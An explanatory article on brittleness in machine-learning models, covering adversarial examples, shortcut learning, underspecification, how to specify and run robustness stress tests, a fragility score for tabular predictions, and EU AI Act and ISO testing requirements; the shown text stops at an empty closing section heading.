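# Brittleness in machine-learning models and how to detect it

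## What it means for a learned model to be brittle

In machine learning, a model is brittle if it performs well within some bounds but fails under changes that should not affect its output. For example, a brittle image classifier might recognise cows in meadows but miss them on beaches, or label a picture correctly until someone alters the pixels by an amount no person can see. The opposite of brittleness is robustness, which means that the output stays correct under a stated set of changes.

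### Classifiers, training and gradients

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard experimental collection of handwritten digits, each image is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The program learns its rule for connecting pixels to labels from labelled examples, which its builders split at random into a training set and a test set. They adjust the rule until it fits the training set, then count its errors on the test set. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same source sampled in the same way. Researchers call such data "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

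Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

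Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLU units. The unit max(0, x1 + x2) scores the correct label and max(0, x1 − x2) scores the rival, so the margin is

m(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2).

At the point (1, 0.5) the units give 1.5 and 0.5. The margin is 1 and the answer is correct.

Training also uses a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, this is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.69 at a margin of 0. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each number it depends on changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

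The same calculation works on the inputs. Near (1, 0.5) both units of the small network are active, so the margin simplifies to 2·x2 and its gradient is (0, 2). Small changes to x1 don't affect the margin, but lowering x2 from 0.5 to −0.1 reduces it to −0.2, which is an error. Anyone who can compute the gradient can therefore tell which input changes can cause an error.

### From expert systems to neural networks

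In the 1980s, people used "brittle" to criticize expert systems, which did not learn but applied rules that their builders had obtained from specialists. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that these programs often owed their success to a narrow focus, and that their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Within those limits, the programs could be very good. One configured more than 97% of the orders for a line of computers.

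*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) described expert systems as brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually did not recognise their own limitations. One example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and scored on a par with specialists when used as intended. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then.

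One of two quite different cures proposed for brittleness was to give programs a very large store of everyday facts to fall back on. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed brittleness on missing general knowledge and set out to spend a decade writing such a store. The later paper *Common Sense Reasoning* gives the same explanation, with the example of a skin-disease program whose rules are useless outside its domain.

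John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, tried to avoid brittleness through learning, and titled his 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness". The retrospective *Adaptive Computation* describes the systems he designed, in which if-then rules compete to act, rules that lead to rewards gain strength, and a genetic algorithm recombines them into new rules for unfamiliar situations. In *Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull quotes a promise Holland and his co-authors also made in 1986, of learning without the "brittleness" characteristic of most expert systems.

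Learning did take over the field, mostly through neural networks, but the learned models were still brittle. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a trained image network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. One of their digit classifiers misread only 1.64% of test images, but an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on its own training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Unlike MYCIN, which failed on a disease far from its specialty, these networks failed on images nearly identical to ones they had classified correctly.

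### Lohn's definition and Lohn's doubts

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) split brittleness into two claims, that a component works very well within some bounds and that it breaks readily outside them. Lohn was writing about certifying critical systems such as aircraft and cars, and argued that neither claim clearly held for the deep networks of the time.

Lohn assessed good performance within bounds, the first half of the definition, using ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The best classifiers of 2020 put the right label first for somewhat under 90% of its test images. That is impressive for the task, but their failure rate is still orders of magnitude higher than that of the systems safety certifiers usually approve. On this view, the networks were too unreliable, even on familiar data, to meet the first half of the definition. To test whether they break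 readily, Lohn degraded photographs in steps and found that accuracy mostly declined gradually instead of collapsing, in a way "not so starkly different from humans", although Lohn did not test humans on those images.

The point about reliability is sound, but the acceptable error rate depends on the use. An error rate of one in fifty is fine for sorting holiday photographs but far too high for operating brakes. The gradual decline in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average over many images. Suppose each of a thousand photographs flips from right to wrong at its own level of blur, and those levels are spread evenly. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line, even though the model fails suddenly on each photograph.

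Lohn also set deliberate attacks partly aside, remarking that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, yet nobody calls cars brittle for it. That is reasonable for a certifier, who can leave some sabotage to the law. But the comparison is loose, because draining the fluid damages the car, while an adversarial example changes neither the model nor the right answer.

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a model as robust if its performance does not fall below a permitted tolerance when its inputs vary within a specified domain of changes. Unless the changes and the tolerance are stated, "brittle" and "robust" describe only an impression of the model.

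### Low accuracy, overconfidence and ordinary uncertainty

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly steady under any change, but it is useless. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore treat good performance on data like the training data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Most inaccurate models are easy to tell from brittle ones, but a simple linear classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues is harder to place. It was trained under a heavy penalty on large weights and got 20% of test digits wrong, yet driving its accuracy to zero took an average change of 0.14, more than twice what the network with 1.64% error needed. It hardly counts as brittle, since it never worked well, and anyone who looked only at its error rate or only at the change needed to break it would misjudge it.

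A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than its rate of being right. A brittle model need not be overconfident on ordinary inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a network that was right on 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard networks of this type often report 95% confidence or more on the images they get right, which is close to that accuracy. But the network's accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 8/255.

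In the same work, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that it had a cat, though a person would still see only noise. The network was plainly overconfident, but it is doubtful that it was also brittle, because noise has no correct label that the model could have kept. For this reason, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, exclude white noise, which has no intended solution, from good tests. Noise becomes a brittleness test only if someone has required the model to decline such inputs.

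Ordinary uncertainty is the error that no model could remove, because the input does not determine the answer. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7. If a change to the input destroys the information needed to answer correctly, the resulting failure is not brittleness, because the change was relevant to the answer.

Speech recognition shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model is brittle. Lohn compared published error rates for Deep Speech 2, a system that turns speech into text, with those of human transcribers. On clean recordings of read text, the system got 5.15% of words wrong and the people 5.83%. On speakers with Indian accents, the figures were 22.89% and 22.15%. Errors rose about fourfold for both, so the increase alone doesn't show that the system is brittle. The recordings may have been unclear, or the transcribers may have been unused to the accent. In the second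 case, a listener from India would do better, and the system's errors would count as brittleness. The evidence is clearer for recordings with real background noise, where the system got 21.59% of words wrong and the people 11.84%, so people could still make out many of the words the system got wrong.

### Three kinds of brittleness, and why test scores miss them

A test score estimates only the average loss on new data from the training distribution, so a model can have an excellent score and still be brittle in any of three ways.

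A brittle model may be sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In the standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical. Held-out images almost never include such copies, which are called adversarial examples. As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers on a line, in that a random draw almost never hits one, yet almost every point has one nearby. They had not measured how common adversarial examples are.

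A model's performance may decline under distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector could identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combine that with the pneumonia rate there. Randomly splitting the scans into training and test sets puts scans from the same hospitals in both, so the test scans carry the same tokens as the training scans.

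A model may also depend on accidents of its training data, such as a coincidence in how the examples were collected or a few examples that another sample would have left out. Retraining the model on newly collected data, or on only part of the original data, exposes this dependence because the new model gives different answers to the same inputs. Comparing test scores may not reveal the problem, since both models may score equally well.

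Real failures often belong to more than one kind. The hospital token, for example, was an accident of data collection that a distribution shift exposed.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trace many of these failures to shortcuts, decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

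The example also shows why more testing of the same sort would not have helped. At least three rules fit the data: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. All three pass any test with the original layout. Varying the positions rules out the location rule, and varying the sizes rules out pixel counting. Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules as nested sets, in which some conceivable rules fit the training data, some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of those are what the builders intended.

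Training tends to find the wrong features because it favours any feature that separates the labels, and once a simple predictor works, learning more features does little to reduce the standard loss. A model may identify cows by the grass they stand on, for example, because grass is easier to detect. A bigger dataset does not fix this by itself, since cows mostly stand on grass in large collections too. Later papers describe the same mechanism in other cases. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks for tasks such as tissue and textile classification relied mostly on a few coarse components of the image. Large models could reduce the problem, but they required a lot of computation and were sometimes less accurate than a small model trained without the shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation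 Benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that training data and its augmentation can matter as much as the network's design.

Identifying the shortcut is harder in a real model than in a toy one. Geirhos and colleagues' best-known example is that image networks classify objects by texture and largely ignore shape, so they label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this claim.

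### Underspecified training

A model learns some shortcuts because the data force it to and others by chance, and the two kinds need different remedies. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates the forced kind with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect something the doctor knew that the rest of the image doesn't show. If so, a model that ignored the ink would score worse on the test data, and any training process that aims for the best score will produce a model that uses it.

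In other cases the intended rule would score just as well, but nothing in the training process selects it. D'Amour and colleagues call such a process underspecified because it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Suppose a model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, that are equal in all the training data, and the right output is their common value. The rules "return x1", "return x2" and "return the average" all fit that data perfectly, but given the input (2, 0), they return 2, 0 and 1.

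If the data force models to learn a shortcut, models trained in the same way should fail alike, whereas an underspecified training process should produce models that fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only choices that don't affect the test score, such as the random seed. In every application they tried, the copies behaved differently under stress tests, and even the shortcuts they learned differed. So underspecification mostly complements the shortcut account, by explaining which shortcut a given model learns. It also means that a better rule need not lower test accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies the idea to a prostate cancer model.

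### High input dimension

Neither account explains why the harmful changes can be so small. Part of the reason is that many small effects can add up. If a linear score over 784 pixels has weights that are all 0.5 or −0.5, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.92. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.5 × √784 = 0.14. The chosen change is therefore 28 times as strong as random noise of the same size, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This fits the digit experiments, in which noise was harmless. It also fits the observation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

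Brittleness depends on training as well as input dimension. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the same 784 pixels with increasing penalties on large weights, and the change needed to make them fail rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a version of the geometric account that allows for this. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimate how many dimensions that region fills. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. A region that fills nearly all the dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region. If this account is right, networks with smaller regions should be more robust, and across 18 networks they were.

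The correlation is good evidence that fragility and high measured dimension go together, but weaker evidence about which causes the other. The researchers sampled each region by starting from random noise and adjusting it to raise the network's confidence until it passed the threshold. If a network is easy to push into any class, the noise needs little adjustment, so the samples stay nearly as spread out as the original noise. Fragility could therefore produce a high measured dimension, just as high dimension could produce fragility.

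Transfer between networks is the best evidence that adversarial examples also reflect something in the data. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples against one digit network and tested them on another, trained on entirely separate images. At their original size, the perturbations produced an error rate of 5.9%, not far above the 2.4% from random noise. Enlarged to 0.1, they produced 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. If the weak spots came only from chance effects in one training run, a network trained on different images should not share them. The low error rate at the original size suggests that the exact position of the weak spots still differs between networks.

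Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks use features that predict the label on clean data but do not survive small changes to the input. This would explain why a change that fools one network can also fool others, since different networks can learn the same features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging harmful changes from several networks produced recognisable shapes, such as a frog, but its experiments do not rule out other causes.

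A more recent proposal explains brittleness through both features and geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) builds on the fact that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, but that those features then interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains why ordinary tests rarely reveal this interference. A natural image activates few features at once, which keeps the interference small, while an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produce. In small models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

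*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) then tested the connection on artificial data in which the experimenters had chosen which features would survive small changes. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the features that would not survive. Nobody has a list of which features would survive in natural photographs, so the same check is not yet possible on them.

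## Choosing the changes to test and measuring the decline

To test a model for brittleness, an assessor must first specify which changes the model should withstand. The specification has two parts. The perturbation set contains all the changed versions of an input that the model must handle correctly, and the output condition defines what counts as correct.

### Writing a specification

In its standard on proving properties of neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) gives the example of requiring a network that correctly classifies a photograph as a car to do the same for every version of it rotated by up to 5 degrees. This requirement is local because it covers only one photograph and its rotations. A global requirement covers every possible input, but people can rarely write one. It is feasible for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs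 are quantities with known valid ranges, but not for a car classifier, because nobody can list the ranges of pixel values that make up a car.

The output condition can require the correct label or only an unchanged one. Checking for an unchanged label requires no labelled data, but a model that gives the same wrong label before and after the change will pass. An assessor can also limit how far the model's confidence may drop, or require the model to hand control to a person.

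Sometimes the output ought to change. ISO therefore distinguishes stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, from sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. Stability is desirable when the change is noise, and sensitivity when the change carries information. (A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when the input changes are informative. That contradicts the definition and looks like a slip.)

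### Size, physical change and missing information

The simplest perturbation sets limit the size of the change, which can be measured in different ways. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which it alters any single input value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, which is ordinary straight-line distance. If a change alters each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by 0.01, its L-infinity norm is 0.01 and its L2 norm is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. An L2 limit of 0.28 also allows a change that alters one pixel by 0.28 and leaves the rest alone, which an L-infinity limit of 0.01 forbids.

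The L-infinity limit is usually written ε (epsilon). In the small example network, the margin near the point (1, 0.5) is 2·x2, so a change of at most ε can lower it no further than 2·(0.5 − ε) = 1 − 2ε. The network therefore meets the specification for every ε below 0.5. The L2 limit is also 0.5, because the smallest change that causes an error alters only x2. In image networks, where harmful changes spread over many pixels, the two limits can differ greatly.

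Sets like these are convenient for mathematics but describe the physical world badly. If a camera moves so that a pattern of fine black and white stripes shifts by one stripe, every pixel changes by the maximum possible amount, yet a person sees the same stripes. A set with a small ε contains hardly any of the changes that moving a camera causes, so a model can be robust to every change in the set and still fail when someone tilts the camera.

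For physical changes, it makes more sense to limit the physical quantity, such as the width of a blur, the shift in brightness or the angle of the camera. The resulting perturbation sets often have only one or two dimensions. An assessor can cover rotations from −5 to 5 degrees in half-degree steps with 21 test images, although the model could still pass at 2 and 2.5 degrees and fail at 2.3. Some changes, such as summer turning to winter, have no simple formula, but a generator can learn the perturbation set from examples. Changes to the wording of a prompt don't have a natural unit of size either.

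Information can also go missing, for example when a sensor fails, an object is half hidden or someone leaves a field on a form blank. The specification then has to state what replaces the missing value. A black square, a grey square and a square in the picture's average colour can all hide the same part of an image, but a model may respond differently to each.

### Changes that alter the right answer

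A perturbation set is valid only if every change in it leaves the right answer the same. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 5 degrees leaves it a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees produces a 9. A model that then answers 9 is correct, but a test that still expects a 6 would count it as brittle.

The same thing can happen with a limit on size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every image can become uniform grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The grey image therefore belongs to the perturbation set of every 6 and every 9. A classifier gives it only one label, so no classifier can meet the specification for both digits. Two perturbation sets overlap whenever the original images are within 2ε of each other in the L-infinity norm. To prevent such overlaps between test images with different labels, an assessor can find the closest pair and keep ε below half the distance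 between them. This does not ensure that every image in the set is still recognisable, so people also have to look at samples, especially of the largest changes.

Lohn noted that blocking out part of a picture in a degradation test can hide a small object entirely. The resulting drop in accuracy partly reflects ordinary uncertainty, since a person could not name the hidden object either.

A set can also be too narrow. A draft standard on statistical testing (ISO, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Its intended domain includes background noise and borrowed English words, but not Austrian German. Testing on Austrian German can still help users know what to expect from the recogniser on such speech.

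The draft also counts a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern. Suppose the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for men and 4% for women. With equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 7%. If 80% of the speakers are men, it rises to 8.8%, although no recording has changed. A test that only alters individual recordings would miss this increase.

### Worst case, average or probability

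An assessor also has to choose how to count errors. In the example network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, x1 can range from 0.4 to 1.6 and x2 from −0.1 to 1.1. The network errs exactly where x2 is negative, which is 0.1/1.2, or 8.3%, of the perturbation set. At a second test point, (1, 0.7), with the same correct label, x2 never falls below 0.1, so the network makes no errors.

Worst-case error is the share of test points for which at least one allowed change causes an error. Here it is one out of two, or 50%. Average error is the error rate over all points and changes, which is 4.2% if every change is equally likely. Probability of error is calculated separately for each point, and is 8.3% for the first and zero for the second. If the limit is 5%, the network passes on average error but fails on probability of error at the first point.

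Worst-case error is the right choice if someone may attack the model, because an attacker will look for the most harmful change. For weather or sensor noise, which nobody chooses, average error is more informative if the test weights each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a road camera misclassifies 1% of images in clear weather, 5% in light fog and 40% in heavy fog, and that these conditions make up 95%, 4% and 1% of its use. Its overall error rate is 0.95% + 0.2% + 0.4% = 1.55%. About a quarter of the errors occur in heavy fog, which makes up only 1% of the camera's use. Lohn made a similar proposal for certifying critical systems, which would have to reach a required level of performance at each degree of departure from the training data.

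Safety engineers usually state limits on failure as probabilities per hour or per use, and these limits can be very strict. Lohn applied them to a classifier that processes ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour. Even the least demanding level in aviation allows only about one failure in a thousand hours, so the classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. A test on a thousand images is far too small to confirm that.

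### Graded stress tests

A graded stress test applies a change at increasing strength and measures how performance declines. The steps are:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on unchanged inputs.
2. Choose one kind of change and a series of levels, from barely noticeable up to the strongest at which people can still answer.
3. Apply every level to every input, without retraining the model, and record the accuracy at each level.
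4. Record the first level at which the model gets each individual input wrong, because the average curve can't show whether single answers fail suddenly.
5. Repeat with other changes, and then with combinations that are likely to occur together, such as darkness and motion blur.

Several scores summarise the result in one number. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score, which is the accuracy on changed inputs divided by the accuracy on clean ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 63% when images are blurred scores 0.7, while one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. The second model has the better score but is less accurate with or without blur, so a report should always give the clean accuracy alongside the score.

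Another measure, corruption error, divides a model's error rate by that of AlexNet, an early image network, on the same corruptions at five levels of severity. This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Effective robustness compares a model with many others. If models with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 65% on a shifted test set and a new model with the same clean accuracy reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. This helps show whether a model handles the shift unusually well or is simply more accurate everywhere.

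### Lohn's ten degradations

Lohn's graded stress test applied ten degradations, at ten levels each, to 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. The degradations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large square covering part of the picture, and many small patches covering about the same total area. Five networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) classified the degraded images without any extra training for the test.

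Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. With a single square patch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because each level lengthened the side of the square by the same amount, so halfway along the scale it covered only a quarter of its final area. Scattered patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than a single square of the same total area.

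No network was the most robust to every change. The two VGG networks were similarly steady under changes in brightness, and Inception and Xception were similarly steady under noise. But Inception did badly on darker or brighter pictures, while Xception behaved more like ResNet-50. A single overall score would hide these differences, which matter to anyone choosing a network for night-time use.

Two features of the design weaken Lohn's conclusion that the networks were "not so brittle". The first is the choice of noise levels. Speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, were harder for the networks than for people, so Lohn used a milder range for both. Spreading a mild range over ten levels makes a decline look more gradual. The curves would have fallen more steeply if the scale had run up to the point where people start to struggle, as it did for most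 of the other degradations. That the networks had more difficulty than people with these two kinds of noise is itself a sign of brittleness.

The second problem is that people were not tested on the same pictures. The sample size is less of a problem. With 1,000 images, each accuracy figure has a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which is small enough to show the overall shape of a curve but not small differences between networks.

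The Deep Speech 2 comparison that Lohn cited does include human transcribers. On one set of sentences read from a newspaper, the system got 3.10% of words wrong and the transcribers 5.03%. On speakers with Commonwealth accents, the error rates rose to 14.85% for the system and 8.15% for the transcribers. The system's rate was nearly five times as high as on the newspaper sentences, while the human rate was only 1.6 times as high. The system did better than people or about equally well on all four sets of read text, and worse on all six sets with accents or noise.

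Lohn called the decline gradual and comparable in size to that of humans. The results for newspaper text and Commonwealth accents suggest otherwise, since the system did better than people on the newspaper text but much worse on the accents, which people handled fairly well. The true effect of an unfamiliar accent may be even larger, because the system's training data may have included some of these accents.

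The five image networks date from 2014 to 2016, so their curves do not show how a current vision model declines. Anyone assessing a newer model has to measure that model's own curve.

### Removing evidence from tabular data

Many models used for decisions about credit or customers work on tables, in which each row is a case and each column a field, such as income or age. Blur and rotation make no sense here, but fields can be missing, late or out of date. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, describe a graded stress test for such failures. It examines one prediction at a time, as follows:

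1. Group the columns by the original field they came from, so that the several columns encoding a person's occupation, for example, count as one group.
2. Choose a neutral replacement for each group, such as the average in the training data.
3. Replace each group on its own and record how far the margin drops. The margin here belongs to the label that the model originally predicted, whether or not it was correct.
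4. Rank the groups by that drop, then replace them cumulatively, starting with the most influential.
5. Record the number of groups replaced when the prediction first flips.
6. Measure how much of the margin the model loses along the way.
7. In separate trials, weaken the evidence partially and record the lowest severity at which the prediction flips.

In step 6, the method calculates the area of margin collapse. At each stage, it divides the margin lost so far by the original margin, counting any gain as zero. It then averages the results over all stages, including the starting point. Suppose a credit model approves an applicant with 90% confidence. With two possible labels, the margin on the paper's logarithmic scale is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Replacing income reduces the margin to 1.1. Replacing employment as well reduces it to −0.55, which flips the prediction, and replacing age too reduces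 it to −1.1. The relative losses are 0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5, so the area is 3.25/4 = 0.81.

A combined score then ranks predictions by fragility. The score is 1 − e^(−u), where u is the average of three terms: the area of margin collapse, one divided by the number of groups at the first flip, and one divided by the lowest severity at which partial weakening causes a flip. The last term is averaged over the kinds of weakening and is zero if none causes a flip. If partial weakening never flips the applicant's prediction, u is (0.81 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.44 and the score is 0.35. If the only kind of weakening tested causes a flip at a severity of 0.2, the last term becomes 5 and the score rises to 0.88. Although the three terms have equal weights, a flip under slight weakening can therefore dominate the score.

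Cenacchi and colleagues tested the method on linear models, tree-based models and neural networks, using seven public datasets: Adult, Bank, Credit-G, Default, Electricity, HELOC and Covertype. They counted a prediction as a brittle high-confidence case if the model was at least 90% confident but either changed its answer or lost at least half its margin under random masking, dropout or noise. The score did not use these random stresses, so the experiment tested whether fragility under one kind of stress predicts fragility under another.

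The combined score reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.915, which is the probability that a randomly chosen brittle case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen case that is not brittle. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On individual datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.831 on HELOC to 0.962 on Default. Reviewers who checked only the 20% of cases with the highest scores would catch 88.9% of the brittle ones according to the paper's text, or 91.4% according to its table. Checking the same share ranked by confidence or related scores would catch between 31.8% and 37.4%.

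The method outperforms simpler ones, but by less than the headline figure. Cenacchi and colleagues report an AUROC improvement of 0.405 over the best confidence-type score, which had 0.510. Ranking by plain confidence got 0.434, but reversing that ranking would give 0.566, since a result below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. A method that measures how much each field contributed to the prediction got 0.718, and the improvement over that is about 0.2. The area of margin collapse was weak by itself, with 0.590 in the main results. In a smaller test of the separate components, the number of groups at the first flip was the most informative.

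The random stresses also resemble those used to produce the score, since both remove or disturb fields artificially. In a more realistic test, the researchers removed fields according to patterns of missing values already present in the data. The AUROC fell to 0.827, which is still good and is probably a better guide to performance in practice. They did not test the method on records of real failures.

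In the tests on tables, some confident predictions collapsed after the loss of a few fields, while others weakened gradually. The most accurate model was often not the steadiest. On Credit-G, one simple neural network had the smallest average margin collapse but also the lowest accuracy by AUROC, 0.735 compared with 0.811 for the best model.

### Why this "certificate" is no guarantee

Cenacchi and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a reproducible record of what happened in particular trials. In robustness research, the word usually means a guarantee that no counterexample exists within stated bounds, and they say explicitly that theirs is not a formal guarantee. Two assessors who use the same model, groups, replacements and levels will get the same record, but it does not cover combinations they did not try.

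The ranking in step 4 can miss the most harmful combination. Suppose income and tax paid carry nearly the same information. Replacing either one alone has little effect, because the model can rely on the other, so both rank low. Replacing them together might flip the prediction, but the method may never replace only those two.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers searched all combinations of groups in 2,048 cases small enough to allow it. The method found the smallest number of groups that flips the prediction in 86.9% of cases and overestimated it in 9.2%. The method can't find a smaller number than an exhaustive search, so these figures should add up to 100%, but the remaining 3.9% is unexplained. Overestimates are dangerous because they make the prediction look better supported than it is.

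A flip can be the right response to missing data. If an applicant's income decides whether a loan is affordable, a good model should change its answer, or at least become less confident, when income is missing. The test doesn't check what the right answer would be without that field. It can identify predictions that depend on little evidence, but a person has to judge whether that dependence is reasonable.

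### What the law and technical standards require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and may use backup systems to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

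Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which perturbations to test, how to measure error or what threshold to apply. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness score. It leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and aims to help those writing the missing standards.

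As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

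Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. This duty concerns large-scale risks and does not require general testing for brittleness.

European standards bodies are writing a standard on trustworthiness that covers robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the first part of the standard as still in development, although a related standard on quality management has come out.

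The ISO/IEC 24029 series is voluntary but much more specific about testing. The first part, from ISO (2021), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, covers mathematical proof, and the third covers statistical tests. Voting on the third part's draft had closed by June 2026, but ISO still listed it as under development, so its requirements may change.

The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain, the changes the system should withstand and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour under those changes. It must set and justify a threshold before the test, so that it cannot choose one the model happens to pass. It must then measure the drop in performance for each change separately where possible, and for meaningful combinations. After deployment, it must repeat the assessment regularly with data from actual use. ISO also recommends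 checking again when the network moves to different hardware, since a change in numerical precision can affect robustness.

In the tests by Cenacchi and colleagues, confidence was a poor guide to which predictions would fail. An assessor who follows the draft should therefore be cautious about its suggestion that consistently high confidence may be a sign of robustness. The assessor should treat confidence as extra information and base the verdict on measured errors.

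## Searching for harmful changes with gradients

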